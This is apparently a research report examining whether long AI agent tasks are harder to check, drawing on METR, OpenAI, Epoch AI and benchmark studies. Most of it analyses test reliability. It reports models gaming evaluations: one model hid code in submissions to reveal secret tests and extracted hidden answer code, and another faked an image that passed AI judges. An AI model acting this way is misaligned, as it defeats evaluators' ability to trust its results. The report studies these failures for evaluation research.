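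The relationship between pay and the overall score also depends on the version of the ratings. Both versions compare occupations using positions from October 2022 and adjust for seniority. In the earlier version, multiplying pay by 2.7 went with a score about 13 points higher. In the revised version, the same increase went with a score 1.5 points lower, with a standard error of 2.7, so the estimate is indistinguishable from zero. The relationship with seniority is more stable, as scores in both versions are highest for people in the middle of the hierarchy and fall towards the top.

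Most jobs mix different kinds of work, so averages for occupations can't show how much of the pay goes to narrow, checkable tasks. A highly paid lawyer may spend the morning checking references and the afternoon advising a client whether to settle. The highest-scoring occupations in the earlier version were data entry keyers, correspondence clerks and proofreaders. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink note that some high-scoring occupations are among the lower-paid, which gives firms less reason to automate them. If high-scoring tasks within occupations also tend to be lower-paid, a company that accepts Aguirre's limits would give up more of its potential income than the 32% figure suggests.

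## Whether longer work is harder to check

The ratings of occupational tasks don't record length, so they can't show whether longer work is harder to check. Studies of AI agents usually do, and several compare a quick automatic check with a slower, more thorough one. Nearly all of these studies are about software.

### What METR's messiness scores measure

Kwa and colleagues scored METR's test tasks for messiness, leaving out the single-step tasks that take a person less than a minute. Two contractors and a researcher noted which of 16 features each task had, and a task's score is the number of features it has. The features include opponents who exploit mistakes, conditions that change while the agent works, limited resources, and the risk of an irreversible mistake. Only five of the 16 are closely related to checking, and some of those make checking harder only for whoever is doing the task.

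| Feature | What it means | Harder for someone else to check? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring is not purely automatic | A person scores part of the result, or no program enforces one of the rules | Yes |
| Unstated purpose | A result can meet the written conditions and still be useless | Yes |
| Incomplete description of the scoring | The doer doesn't know exactly what earns marks | Not if the scorer knows |
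| No way to check midway | The doer can't easily test an answer before handing it in | Not necessarily |
| Unclear causes | The doer can't tell whether an effect came from its own actions | Often |

The tasks scored 3.2 on average, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Longer tasks tended to be messier, and very few short tasks had high messiness scores. AI agents also failed at messy tasks more often than task length would predict, with each extra point of messiness lowering the success rate by about 8 percentage points. This is a rough approximation that can't hold for very messy work. A research paper with a score of 12 would be almost nine points messier than the average test task, so the predicted success rate would fall by 71 percentage points. If an agent would otherwise complete the task half the time,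 its predicted success rate would be negative.

Kwa and colleagues warn that they chose the features partly because they expected current models to struggle with them, so messiness may appear to hurt performance more than it does. This choice may also have strengthened the link between messiness and task length, because they expected every feature to make a task harder, and harder tasks usually take people longer.

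A messy task can still be easy to check. A dealer who bids for bonds in a live auction faces rivals, changing prices, a limited budget and irreversible mistakes, but anyone can see afterwards what the dealer bought and for how much. Two of the METR tasks that agents found hardest for their length involve guessing a hidden function when each attempt to learn about it carries a penalty. The agent struggles to tell whether its guess is right, but the scorer can compare the guess with the known answer.

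In one small experiment, Kwa and colleagues made a task messier and longer without changing how easy it was to check. The original task was to find a fact in a folder of research papers. They gave the files and folders meaningless names and removed the name of the report from the instructions. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the answer was still a single number that a program could compare with the correct one. OpenAI's o1 succeeded 50% of the time on the messier version, up from 34% on the original, because the report's name had often led it to search for the wrong words.

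The messiness scores are therefore only indirect evidence about length and verifiability, and METR's choice of automatically scorable tasks limits them further.

### How long a reviewer needs

Kwa and colleagues have some direct evidence from a handful of repairs to METR's own code. Reviewers read each attempt and scored it from 0 (needs fundamental rework) to 1 (ready to use). The repairs did not have to come with automatic tests. The programmers who maintain the code had taken between five minutes and almost four hours to make the repairs themselves.

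Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to score an attempt, and outside contractors took 8. Harder repairs generally took much longer to score than easier ones, but every repair took less time to score than to make, which fits Christiano's view that checking is easier than producing.

The contractors were less consistent as well as slower. Scores from different maintainers correlated at about 0.9, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for contractors. The same work can therefore be easy to check for someone who knows the project and hard for an equally skilled outsider. If only a long project's own team has that knowledge, an independent reviewer may be hard to find.

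### Passing the tests and being usable

Automatic tests are cheaper than reviewers, but they check less. METR (2025) compared the two on 18 real changes to two large open-source projects. Each change had taken the original programmer between 20 minutes and four hours, and 1.3 hours on average. One change required a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji in half. METR gave the same instructions to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then ran the original programmers' tests, which the agent had not seen.

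The agent passed the tests on 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers then carried out a *holistic review* of 15 attempts, which means that they judged whether the project could use the whole change as it stood. None of the 15 was good enough. Four of them had passed the tests, and these are the faults the reviewers found in those four:

| Fault | Changes with the fault |
|---|---|
| Too few new tests to protect the code in future | 4 of 4 |
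| Missing or poor documentation | 3 of 4 |
| Breaks the project's formatting rules | 3 of 4 |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to read | 2 of 4 |
| Main function missing or incorrect | 1 of 4 |

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these four changes usable, about a third of the average time for writing a change from scratch. The estimate is rough, and the people who made it don't maintain the projects. Both projects are large and have unusually high standards, so the same work might have been acceptable in other projects.

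Most of these faults have little to do with length. The tests covered what the code does when it runs, but the projects' maintainers also cared about what future programmers would have to read and change. Software can easily check some of these additional requirements, such as whether code follows formatting rules, but someone has to read the documentation to know whether it is clear.

In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified, the collection of software repairs described earlier. About nine in ten of these changes had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and nobody told them which changes came from an AI system. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so part of any rejection rate reflects differences of opinion between reviewers.

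After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Across all the repairs, the agents' approval rate was 24 percentage points lower than their test score. Maintainers rejected many of the changes for poor style, but others didn't fix the reported problem or broke something else. METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what AI systems can do, because the agents had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after comments, and the newest model dated from September 2025.

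The two studies also allow a rough comparison by length. The original changes averaged about 17 lines in the maintainer study and more than 500 in the earlier one. Reviewers accepted some of the test-passing work in the maintainer study and none in the earlier one, as one would expect if tests were less reliable for longer work. But the earlier study had only four test-passing changes. In the maintainer study, reviewers approved between a third and a half of test-passing changes before the adjustment. At those rates, all four would be rejected by chance between 6% and 20% of the time. The studies also used different models, projects and reviewers, and METR says their results are not strictly comparable.

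In the maintainer study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when its work was judged by tests, but only about 8 minutes when it was judged by maintainers. A constant rejection rate can produce such a drop, so the drop alone doesn't show that tests become less reliable as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 75% of eight-minute tasks and 50% of fifty-minute tasks, and maintainers accept two-thirds of passing work whatever its length. They will accept its work on 50% of the eight-minute tasks and 33% of the fifty-minute ones. The time horizon, which is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, falls from 50 minutes to 8 even though the tests are equally reliable at both lengths.

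### Faults in the tests themselves

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

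The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. One problem asked for an improvement to a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution with any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered things that the instructions had left out. For example, one problem's instructions described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests required fixes for three faults.

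GPT-5.2 still passed the tests for 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the instructions did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had recalled the setting from a later version of the software. All the frontier models that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which had probably been in their training data. A model can therefore pass by memorizing the original repair rather than working out a new one.

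OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. The engineers were more than twice as likely as the first review to report tests that were too lenient, which they considered the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

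The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests, lucky guesses and memorized solutions could have helped. The score may therefore include incomplete work, and the tests may have rejected some good work.

The audits don't show that longer tasks have worse tests. At least 16% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are broken, compared with about 30% in SWE-Bench Pro. But the audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it would have missed most tests that were too easy to pass. OpenAI had also chosen the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified from a set of 1,699 that engineers had screened for faults.

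OpenAI blames how programmers originally wrote the problem descriptions and tests. They wrote the descriptions for colleagues, often in the middle of long discussions, and the tests to confirm one particular solution. Outsiders then took both out of that setting and treated them as complete requirements. A longer task leaves more to settle in discussion, so length could make this problem worse, but a one-line repair can have it too.

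### When an agent attacks the check

In June 2026, METR (2026) could not settle on a figure for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

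| How METR treats attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result.

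When METR excluded attempts that involved cheating, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks, so every attempt at those tasks must have involved cheating. The automatic scores were therefore least informative on the tasks where METR most needed them. This doesn't show that models generally cheat more as tasks get longer, because those tasks may simply have been easier to exploit.

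Cheating also weakens the argument that a final check stays easy however long the work takes. A test may give the same result for an honest solution and for one that copies the expected answer. To tell them apart, a reviewer or a monitoring program often has to examine the record of how the agent got there, which is much longer for a day's work than for ten minutes'. Test makers can avoid some of this by building environments in which the agent can't reach the answers. They also have to keep up with AI companies, which can use any automatically graded task for training, as METR pointed out in its January note.

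### Weeks of work with an exact check

Some very long tasks have much better checks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI and METR developed. An AI system must rebuild an existing program without access to its source code or human help. The 25 programs include tools for cryptography, data compression and biology. Epoch AI estimates that the hardest would take an engineer weeks or months to rebuild without AI. According to The Decoder, the new version must reproduce the original's output exactly, including on tests hidden from the system while it works.

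Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a set of biology tools with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. The work took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI estimates an engineer working without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. Even two weeks is far longer than the software repairs in METR's two comparisons.

The check is strong because the original program defines the right answer, so a tester can run both programs on the same input and compare the results. The work can still be very hard. Epoch AI allows up to seven days for each attempt in its main ranking, and one run on one of the largest programs cost $2,600. When The Decoder reported the results, Opus 4.7 led with 56% and every model failed at the most complex programs, though these failures were as easy to detect as the successes.

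A rebuilt program could produce matching output and pass every test, yet have the poor documentation and awkward code that METR's reviewers complained about, making it hard for another programmer to understand and change. Someone who only wants to run the program may not mind, but a laboratory that expects to maintain it for ten years would. The new program may also behave differently on inputs that no test covers, which matters most if an attacker searches for them.

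Memorisation is another possible problem, because models have probably seen some of the original programs during training. Epoch AI checked for this and found that AI systems rebuilt several programs they did not appear to have memorised, and failed to rebuild some they did appear to have memorised. Memorisation therefore can't explain all the successes, though it may have helped.

Mathematics offers an even clearer comparison, because the same proof can get both a weak check and a strong one. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. The proof depended on extensive computer calculations, and after years of work the referees would say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and his colleagues then rewrote it in a formal language so that programs could check every step, and they finished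 in 2014.

A long proof is hard to referee partly because each page is another chance to miss an error. A proof checker is as reliable on the last page as on the first, so a longer proof mostly just needs more computing. Hales's team took more than a decade to rewrite his proof about stacking oranges formally, but an AI system that wrote its proofs formally from the start would spare people that work. People still have to check the formal statement of the theorem, which in Hales's case is short and uses familiar ideas. In a newer field, the statement may depend on many definitions, and an error in one of them could make a theorem easier to prove and much less interesting.

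### Length and missing specifications

Longer work usually has more unwritten requirements, so it is hard to tell whether its length or its incomplete specification makes it difficult to check. Some of these cases have only one of these two traits, which helps separate their effects.

| | The check covers what the user wants | The check leaves out some of what the user wants |
|---|---|---|
| Short work | Finding a number in a folder of papers | Software changes of about 17 lines, where maintainers reject about half of those that pass the tests |
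| Long work | A long formal proof of the right theorem, or a copy of gotree for someone who only needs matching output | Software changes of more than 500 lines, where none of the four that passed the tests was usable |

In these examples, whether the check covers everything the user wants matters more than how long the work takes. Checking stays easy as the work grows from minutes to weeks if the check is complete, but an incomplete check is unreliable even for work that takes less than an hour. There are only a few examples, mostly from software, and researchers chose several of them because they had good checks, so we can't tell from them how often long work is well specified.

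Length still matters, partly because longer tasks have more requirements that someone can forget. If each requirement independently has a 2% chance of being missing from the check, a task with 5 requirements has about a 10% chance that at least one is missing, and a task with 50 has about a 64% chance. If people specified the work more carefully and reduced the 2% to 0.2%, the larger task's chance would fall to about 10%. If the specification were complete, length would not add this risk.

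Other requirements don't multiply this way. A project's rules for formatting and documentation apply equally to a 17-line change and a 500-line change, and the maintainers only have to write them down once. Much of the gap between test results and holistic review comes from general rules like these. Better instructions and a few extra automatic checks could close part of that gap for both short and long work.

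Length accounts for more of the difficulty when a person has to read the work, as the referees of Hales's first proof did. In its January note, METR also expects that AI systems able to do longer tasks will fail in more complicated ways, so people will intervene less often but spend more time on each occasion. A complete specification would help only if a program could check the work instead of a person.

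Complete specifications for long work are probably uncommon, because they take a lot of effort to produce. MirrorCode has them because programmers had already built the original programs, and Hales could state his theorem exactly because the question about spheres was already precise. A clinic that commissions a new booking system may have neither an existing program to copy nor a precisely stated problem. Its staff will discover some of what they need only when patients start using the system, and they will have more left to discover if the system is larger.

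## What uneven agent results show

Most of the evidence on task length and checking comes from software, where AI agents do unusually well. Their results in other work are much more uneven. In mid-2025, the best models could do programming tasks that take a skilled person an hour, but often failed at two-minute tasks on an ordinary computer desktop. A program could check both kinds of task, so something other than checkability must explain the gap.

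### METR's comparison across fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks and from data on Tesla's self-driving system. METR relied mostly on published scores and assumed that success falls with task length along an S-shaped curve. When a benchmark had only an overall score, METR used the steepness of the curve from its own software tasks, where each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

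Models had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, competition mathematics and science questions, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. In visual computer use, where a model works with windows, menus and a mouse, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. In self-driving, they doubled only about every 20 months. These figures are rough, partly because METR had to estimate how long people take on several of the benchmarks.

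Questions about videos did not fit the curve. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below half only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. METR also tested GPT-4o-mini on a benchmark that marks which parts of each video matter for the question, and found no clear link between the length of those parts and the model's success. METR suspects that questions about long videos take no more steps to answer than questions about short ones. People can also skip to the relevant moments, so a video's length is a poor measure of how long a person needs to answer.

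METR's more recent estimates for software run to many hours, though cheating and a shortage of long tasks make them unreliable. Computer use has also improved greatly since 2025.

### Computer use, then and now

The short time horizons for computer use came partly from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks on real operating systems. The median task takes a person about two minutes, and a program checks whether the computer ends up in the right state. The tasks are also fairly narrow, involving 1.35 applications on average, and they leave few decisions to the agent. Even so, models performed far worse on them than in mathematics.

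Poor perception and control were part of the reason. OSWorld attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But METR points out that models also did badly on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks where they could read the page as text, so inaccurate clicks can't be the whole explanation.

By August 2026, the best agent completed 90.2% of tasks in a revised version of the benchmark, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results. Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% without a text description of the screen or special commands for running code. People completed 72% in the original study. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, so agents can hardly score much higher. It also found that about 15% of the tasks need only typed commands in a terminal, and that an agent can do another 30% largely with scripts. Some of the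 progress may therefore reflect better programming rather than better use of a screen.

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaced these short tasks with 108 longer ones, which take a person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim through an old company website. It has to find the right amount among untidy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and respond to a message that arrives during the work. It must also ask the user about an inconsistency that it can't resolve from the records.

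A task has about 27 checkpoints on average. Programs check most of them, and AI judges account for about 12% of the total score. At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 passed every checkpoint on only 20.6% of tasks, although its average partial score was 54.8%. It had completed 83.5% of the tasks in the revised version of the older benchmark. Agents usually handled individual clicks and commands well but forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived late and guessed when they should have asked. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes.

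The newest results on Steel.dev's leaderboard are higher, with Claude Fable 5.1 fully completing 41.7% of tasks and earning a partial score of 77.9%. Anthropic reported these figures itself and changed some of the tasks and grading, so the scores are not directly comparable with the launch results.

### Benchmarks built from paid work

Computer use is only one part of office work. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI study, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own work. One task is to prepare a price quote for medical equipment, and another is to write a report on an insurance claim. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks, with a median length of four hours. For 220 of them, experts compared an AI system's work with a professional's without being told which was which.

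When the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, 74%, according to Brand and Burnham's Epoch AI report *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026).

Checking this work was slow. Professionals took 6.7 hours on average to do each of the 220 tasks, and a grader needed 1.8 hours, or 27% as long, to assess an AI system's version. Two graders agreed only 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the professionals. But if an expert had to review each result and redo the work whenever the human version was better, the process would be only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. With the weaker GPT-4o, it would be slower than working without AI.

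*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI on 240 real freelance projects, such as animated advertisements, architectural drawings and small computer games. The median project length is 11.5 hours. Three reviewers compare each AI result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. They make one overall judgement because AI work sometimes met every item on a checklist but still fell short of professional standards.

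The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects at launch. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, while The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%. Some of the increase probably comes from better tools, longer time limits and a second agent that criticised each draft, as well as better models.

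Reviewers in the original study took 11.4 minutes on average to check work on projects that had taken freelancers a mean of 28.9 hours. This doesn't show that long projects are easy to check, because many of the AI results had obvious faults, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time, but two people who each rejected 97.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. When reviewers had to say which of two AI results was better, or whether they were equal, they agreed 56.9% of the time.

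Checking seems to get harder as the work improves. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The judge then overstated the success of GPT-5.5 by a factor of 2.9 and of Opus 4.8 by a factor of 2.3. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that was supposed to come from its 3D model. Detecting the fake required opening the 3D model in the right software, which AI judges can't yet do reliably.

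### Workers' ratings of AI answers

A much larger study suggests that task length may matter less than METR's results imply. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026) tested 41 language models on written examples of 6,648 tasks from O\*NET. They chose tasks where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. People who had worked in the occupation rated each answer from 1 to 9, without being told that an AI system had written it. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

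The models reached that standard 60% of the time, and their success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. The slope was −0.27, meaning that a tenfold increase in task length lowers the logarithm of the odds of success by 0.27. That would reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%. When the researchers analysed Kwa and colleagues' data in the same way, the slope was −1.08, which would reduce a 60% success rate to about 34%. METR's average slope for individual models is about −2.0 on the same scale.

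Mertens and colleagues call a steep curve a "crashing wave", because a better model can suddenly do tasks that its predecessors nearly always failed. They call a flat curve a "rising tide", because tasks of every length gradually become easier. Their data fit a rising tide. Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks, and in about half of the occupational groups the researchers found no clear effect of length.

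They suggest the curves differ because their tasks are more varied than METR's and often have no single correct answer. They doubt that errors in the workers' estimates of task length explain the difference, since the estimates would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for it.

The method of checking may matter more. Workers read an answer of at most 700 words and could not try it out. Suppose the true success rate falls from 80% on short tasks to 40% on long ones, and workers miss half of the faulty answers. They would report success rates of 90% and 70%. If they missed 80% of the faulty answers on long tasks, they would report 88% instead of 70%, and the decline would almost disappear. The researchers also put all the necessary information in the question, which a person might otherwise spend time finding. If long tasks involve more searching, this made them easier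 for the models than they are in practice.

### Why the link with length varies

The benchmarks differ in length, breadth and kind of check. Brand and Burnham also discuss APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and law tasks, which the table includes for comparison.

| Benchmark | Length for a person | What one task involves | Kind of check | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, revised version | About 2 minutes (median, original version) | Usually one application | Program | 90.2% |
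| OSWorld 2.0 | 1.6 hours (median) | Often several applications and scattered information | Mostly programs | 41.7%, with modified tasks and grading |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours (mean) | One profession, with many irrelevant files | AI judge with a rubric | 30% in February 2026 |
| O\*NET tasks rated by workers | 2.75 hours (median) | One occupation, answered in text | Worker's judgement | 60%, averaged over 41 models |
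| GDPval | 4 hours (median) | One occupation, usually several skills | Expert comparison with human work | 74% in February 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | 11.5 hours (median) | A whole project, often in several media | Human comparison with a freelancer's work | 15.8% |

The scores don't closely follow any of these columns. GDPval tasks take longer than those in APEX-Agents, but models scored much higher on GDPval. One reason may be that APEX-Agents revised its tasks to make them harder for AI systems. The benchmarks also define success differently, since an agent can succeed on GDPval by matching one professional's work but must pass every checkpoint to complete an OSWorld 2.0 task.

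Differences between benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about how task length affects success. Comparisons within each benchmark are more useful, but their results conflict. In GDPval, models did best on tasks of up to two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. In OSWorld 2.0, full completion fell almost to zero on the longest tasks, although partial scores stayed high. In the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as projects got longer and may have risen slightly.

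Strict grading, which requires an agent to pass every checkpoint, explains part of the contrast. If an agent passes each checkpoint 97% of the time, independently of the others, it completes 74% of tasks with 10 checkpoints but only 44% of tasks with 27. A reviewer who judges the result as a whole may forgive a small fault, so a longer task doesn't necessarily add more ways to fail.

The time people spend on a task is also a poor measure of its difficulty for a machine. Animating five features of a pair of earbuds took a freelancer 60 hours, and Brand and Burnham think such projects take long mainly because they involve many fiddly details. A computer can do some of that work in minutes. However, agents still fail most projects in the Remote Labor Index, so their success rate can't be much lower on long ones. A clearer link between project length and success may appear as models improve.

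Computer use looks more like METR's software tasks than like the workers' ratings. If Opus 4.8's success rate of 83.5% on two-minute tasks fell along METR's usual curve, it would complete about 15% of 1.6-hour tasks. With the slope of −0.27, it would complete about 76%. The actual figure was 20.6%. This calculation is rough because it treats every task as having the median length, but it suggests that length could account for the whole drop between the two versions of OSWorld. The longer tasks also use more applications and change while the agent works, so the scores can't separate the effect of length from that of breadth.

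### What the benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks built from paid work also leave out tasks that are hard to score. Mazeika and colleagues began with 64 categories of freelance work and excluded 21. They left out teamwork, projects that require talking to the client, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Their final collection covers 23 categories. GDPval, by Patwardhan and colleagues, excludes tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. Experts judged 89% of its tasks well specified.

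OSWorld 2.0 found the same problem when auditing its checks. In a task that asks for the shortest walking route, for example, a program that checks only the places along the way could accept a driving route. When the range of valid answers was too wide to check reliably, OSWorld 2.0 made the instructions more precise or dropped the task. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but the remaining tasks, like METR's software tasks, are easier to check than the work they came from.

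Benchmark makers can also compare an agent's work with a finished answer, which ordinary users don't have. In Agents' Last Exam, which covers long professional tasks in 55 fields, programs and AI judges compare the agent's files with hidden reference answers (*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, 2026). The best system passes 45.9% of the 122 public tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Graders of GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also see a professional's version. Someone who needs a new financial model has no such version and would have to check the agent's work another way.

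A benchmark can cover many fields without containing broad tasks. GDPval spans 44 occupations, but each task belongs to only one, so a model could do well on every task and still be unable to run a project that combines several occupations. Brand and Burnham expect high scores on such benchmarks to mean that people delegate more isolated tasks to AI and spend more of their time planning and checking, not that AI takes over whole jobs.

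### From scores to the properties of tasks

A low score shows that a task is hard for current systems under the test's conditions, but not that it is broad, hard to check or full of unsupervised decisions. Transcribing a piece of music takes a skilled person little time, requires one main skill and is fairly easy for another musician to check, but the Center for AI Safety lists it among the jobs that models still can't do. Models also did worse on OSWorld in 2025 than on some difficult mathematics problems, although clicking through a settings menu is no broader or harder to check than such a problem.

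High scores can also mislead, since a model may do well on a task that is hard to check. Logos and written reports were among the few freelance projects that AI systems completed successfully when the Remote Labor Index began. No simple program can score either reliably, but models may be good at both because they were trained on enormous numbers of pictures and documents. Checkability is therefore only one influence on what models can do, along with perception, tools and training on similar material.

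Changing one property of a task while keeping the rest the same gives better evidence. Patwardhan and colleagues did this by cutting their task instructions to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The tasks were otherwise the same, so the drop came from leaving more for the model to work out and decide.

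OSWorld 2.0 tests a related ability by including a simulated user who can answer questions. An agent that guesses instead of asking about a conflicting record makes a decision it could have left to the user, so some of the failures came from agents taking more autonomy than the task required.

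## Whether long work can be divided into parts that people check

An agent can avoid many guesses if users give it a long job in pieces and check each piece before the next one starts. Drexler's services model assumes that people can do this with most valuable work. If they can, even a year-long project may require little autonomy from the AI system, because a person makes the decisions between pieces.

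### How checking changes the odds

Suppose a job has 100 steps, an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. The chance of finishing without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If checks and repairs remove nine errors in ten, each step ends up right 99.9% of the time, and the whole job succeeds about 90% of the time.

| Steps in the job | Success without checks | Success if checks and repairs remove nine errors in ten |
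|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

Checks of this quality let the same agent do a job ten times as long with the same chance of success.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but errors that cluster can do less harm than it predicts. If one misunderstanding spoiled every step in 1% of jobs and nothing else went wrong, each step would still be right 99% of the time, and 99% of jobs would succeed. Errors do more harm than predicted when the checker makes the same mistakes as the agent. If a fifth of the errors come from instructions that both misread, and the checks never catch those, the chance of success falls from 90% to about 76%.

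The calculation also assumes that a reviewer can judge each part alone and that the finished parts fit together. A British clinic's booking system might have one program that keeps the calendar and another that sends reminders. If the calendar stores local time and the reminder program reads it as Greenwich time, both can pass their own tests, but all summer the reminders will give the wrong hour. Someone has to test the two together to find the fault. A system with ten parts has 45 pairs that might be mismatched like this, although many of the pairs will not interact.

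### Errors made while following a plan

A simple way to test the arithmetic is to give a model the plan, so that it only has to carry out the steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In the basic version, the model received one word per turn, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

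If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and nobody corrects errors, a model has probability *s* of completing a task of about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. For a 50% chance of success, the task can have about 69 steps if each step is 99% reliable, and about 693 if each is 99.9% reliable. An improvement that looks trivial on a test of single steps can therefore let a model complete much longer tasks.

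The models did worse than the formula predicts. Qwen3-32B, the best of those tested without written reasoning in this version, almost never got the first word wrong, but fewer than half of its runs were free of errors after 15 turns. The error rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made. With a perfect history, accuracy at the hundredth turn was much higher, though still below its starting level. A check that corrects one error therefore also makes later errors less likely.

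Models that reason in writing before they answer were not affected by their earlier mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues gave them many words in a single turn, GPT-5 could complete more than 2,100 steps, and the second-best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, could complete 432. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one error in 3,000 steps. The best models of 2025 could follow a long, simple plan with hardly any supervision when the researchers had written the plan and every step was of the same kind.

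### When correct parts don't add up

The links between parts can fail more often than the parts themselves. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) joins school mathematics problems into chains in which each answer supplies a number for the next problem, and a program checks only the final answer. In one chain, the model calculates what Weng earns for 50 minutes of babysitting, and the wallet in the second problem costs ten times that amount.

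A small model solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains and 56.8% of three-problem chains, but it solved 35.1% and 20.1%.

Motwani and colleagues explain the gap by multiplying the model's reliability on a single problem by a second factor, its reliability at skills that single problems don't need, such as keeping track of earlier answers. For two-problem chains, the second factor must be 0.351/0.685, or about 0.51. The model therefore failed at these extra skills about half the time, while it failed a single problem about one time in six.

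They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, starting with single problems and working up to chains of five. Success on two-problem chains rose to 58.5%, which puts the second factor at about 0.79. The same amount of training on single problems alone raised it to only 37.1%. Training only on five-problem chains made the model worse at them, because it so rarely earned a reward. In their mathematical model, the number of attempts needed for each training step grows exponentially with chain length if training starts at full length, but only in proportion to chain length if the chains grow gradually.

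The training also raised the model's score on a much harder mathematics competition from 5.1% to 10.5%. Short problems with known answers can therefore teach skills that longer problems need. But even the trained model solved only 9.8% of five-problem chains. If its errors had been independent, its 86.0% success rate on single problems would have given 47% on these chains. Larger models also have some trouble with chains. *R-Horizon*, a benchmark of chained, dependent problems, found that even the most advanced reasoning models did significantly worse on them.

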